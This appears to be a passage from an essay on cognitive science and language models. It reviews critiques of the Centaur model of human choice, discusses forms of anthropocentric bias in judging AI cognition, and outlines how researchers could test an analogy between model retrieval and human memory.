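Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still predicted people's choices much better than the cognitive models did. Centaur might have inferred the task from the remaining text, so Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made larger changes to the prompts for the four tasks on which it had performed best. They deleted the instructions in one condition and everything except the key presses in another. In a third,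 they replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time.

Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on two of the four tasks when only the key presses were left, and on all four when the instructions were missing or misleading. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns and does not really understand the instructions.

A sequence of choices can be predictable even to someone who doesn't know the task. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that has learned only this would have an NLL of

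$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$$

compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. A good NLL is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the task. But Centaur did predict choices better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it used some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

The misleading instruction is harder to interpret. Centaur had to predict the choices of people who had never received it, and the transcripts showed those people pressing other keys as well as J. Because they appeared to disregard the instruction, a good predictor of their next choice should disregard it too. Liu and Ding could have run a better test by giving the same instruction to new participants and comparing their choices with Centaur's.

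Another way to test for shortcuts is to let the model continue from its own choices instead of a person's. Binz and colleagues had done this with three tasks, none of which was among Liu and Ding's four. In a gambling task, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, and the two explored uncertain options to a similar extent. A model that had only learned to repeat itself would be unlikely to match people in both respects. Musslick (2025) compares a reliable simulator of human participants to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, but reports that the behaviour Centaur generates differs systematically from people's.

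Jeffrey Bowers, one of the critics of brain scores, tested Centaur outside the usual range of the experiments. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (*Science*, 2025), he and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, far beyond the usual human span. Psych-101 includes digit-span experiments, but training on human results had not given the model a human limit. They also got it to respond in 1 millisecond. That time was presumably a number in Centaur's text. If so, it shows only that the model had not learned how fast people can react. Bowers concludes that Centaur can't be trusted to generalise beyond its training data.

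In *Centaur: A Model without a Theory*, Bowers and colleagues add that even a model that passed such tests might teach psychologists nothing about why people behave as they do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because the same kind of training could fit almost any data with regular patterns, including data that no human produced.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other models could match the language model Centaur's predictions of human choices. It used the two-step task, in which a participant chooses a spaceship that leads to a planet, then asks an alien there for treasure. Some other language models, given a description of the task but no special training on it, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. In some cases the difference was not statistically significant, though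 this does not show that the models were equally good. If a model without Centaur's training predicts human choices as well as Centaur does, Centaur's accuracy is little evidence that its training produced human-like mechanisms.

Binz has defended Centaur as a practical tool that researchers could use to try out experiments before recruiting participants. His team also used it to improve a theory of how people choose between two products that experts have rated. In an early version of the theory, people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not, and found that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert against the majority. When they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average, the simple theory predicted choices as well as Centaur did. Centaur was useful here because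 it showed which choices were predictable, which did not require it to think like a person.

### Two kinds of bias

People too readily attribute human processes to a language model when its output is fluent. If a reasoning model writes "Wait, let me check that", a reader may assume that it felt doubt. Psychologists who study animals guard against such assumptions with Morgan's canon, the rule that behaviour should not be explained by a higher mental process if a simpler one would do. A model might write the phrase because corrections in its training text often begin that way. Researchers could delete the phrase, let the model continue and see whether it still corrects the mistake.

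The opposite error is to deny that a model has an ability because it does not use the ability as people do. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, calls this semantic anthropocentrism. His example is the assumption that only animals that navigate by sight can have mental maps, when bats might build theirs from echoes. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in an unusual way, which is a good reason to reject its own explanation of how it did the sum, but not to deny that it can add. Tests on many new sums would show whether it adds reliably.

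Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish two forms of anthropocentric bias in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024). One is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, when the format or demands of the task may have caused the failure. The other is to dismiss a successful model because its strategy differs from people's. This second bias can persist however well the model performs, because the objection is to its mechanism. A critic who raises that objection should be able to name inputs on which the model's mechanism would fail and the human one would succeed.

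The label "just next-token predictors" describes the task that language models are trained on. That task can explain particular errors, as McCoy and colleagues showed, but it doesn't determine which procedures a network learns. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that such dismissals need further justification.

Critics may also compare models with an idealised picture of people. Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, because it combines a human-centred standard with confabulation about how well people meet it. For example, a critic might argue that a model can't reason because its explanations leave out what influenced its answer. That standard would also rule out reasoning in Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who did not mention that the position of the items had influenced their choices.

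Buckner makes a similar reply to the complaint that networks need far more examples than people do. If human vision takes in about ten images per second, an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes receives some 6,000 views of it, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Buckner suggests that a fair count could be tens of thousands of examples rather than one. This narrows the gap, though successive views are so similar that an infant would learn much less from 6,000 of them than from 6,000 different toys. The argument is less convincing for the game of Go. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while Buckner estimates that Lee Sedol, the champion it defeated, had played at most 50,000. Lee would have had to replay each game in his mind about 2,000 times to make up the difference.

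Some comparisons are unfair because the tests differ. In some studies comparing apes with children, the children sat on a familiar adult's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen. Image networks usually have to pick a label from a fixed list, even when a picture shows nothing recognizable. When Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone made people choose from such a list in 2019, people could often guess which label a network had given to apparently meaningless images, which suggests that some of the network's strange answers came from the forced choice. A model that fails an unfair test may also fail a fairer one, so researchers should not assume it has the ability.

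### How to judge a proposed analogy

If a researcher proposes that a language model finds facts in its context much as people retrieve memories, the first step is to state the structure that the two are supposed to share. For example, a cue could activate stored items according to how well they match it, with similar items competing. This structure does not include neurons, fading or rehearsal, so differences in these would not count against the analogy.

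The researcher then needs to test a prediction other than the result that inspired the analogy. Models' trouble with repeatedly updated values may have suggested it, so that result cannot also serve as the test. A new experiment could keep the length of the text and the number of values fixed, and vary only the similarity of the categories. If similar items compete, a model should confuse the values of "tools" and "utensils" more often than those of "tools" and "rivers". If only the length of the text matters, the two rates should be the same.

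Even if the model confuses similar categories, competition between matches might not be the cause. To test this, the researcher can replace the attention heads' keys for "utensils" with keys recorded for "rivers", leave the values unchanged, and ask about "tools" again. If competition caused the errors, they should become less frequent. If they don't, the model shares a pattern of errors with people but probably not the proposed mechanism.

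Finally, the researcher should say where they expect the analogy to fail. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener wrote in 1945 that the best material model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same cat. Any other model must differ from its subject somewhere, and an analogy that fits every possible result can't explain any of them. People find letters that rhyme, such as B, D and P, harder to recall in order than letters that don't, such as F, K and R, because they rehearse the letters by silently pronouncing them. A language model doesn't rehearse a list this way, so rhyme should have little effect on its recall. If rhyming letters also proved harder for the model, the researcher would have to find out whether its keys contain information about pronunciation, which a model could have learned from poems and rhyming dictionaries.
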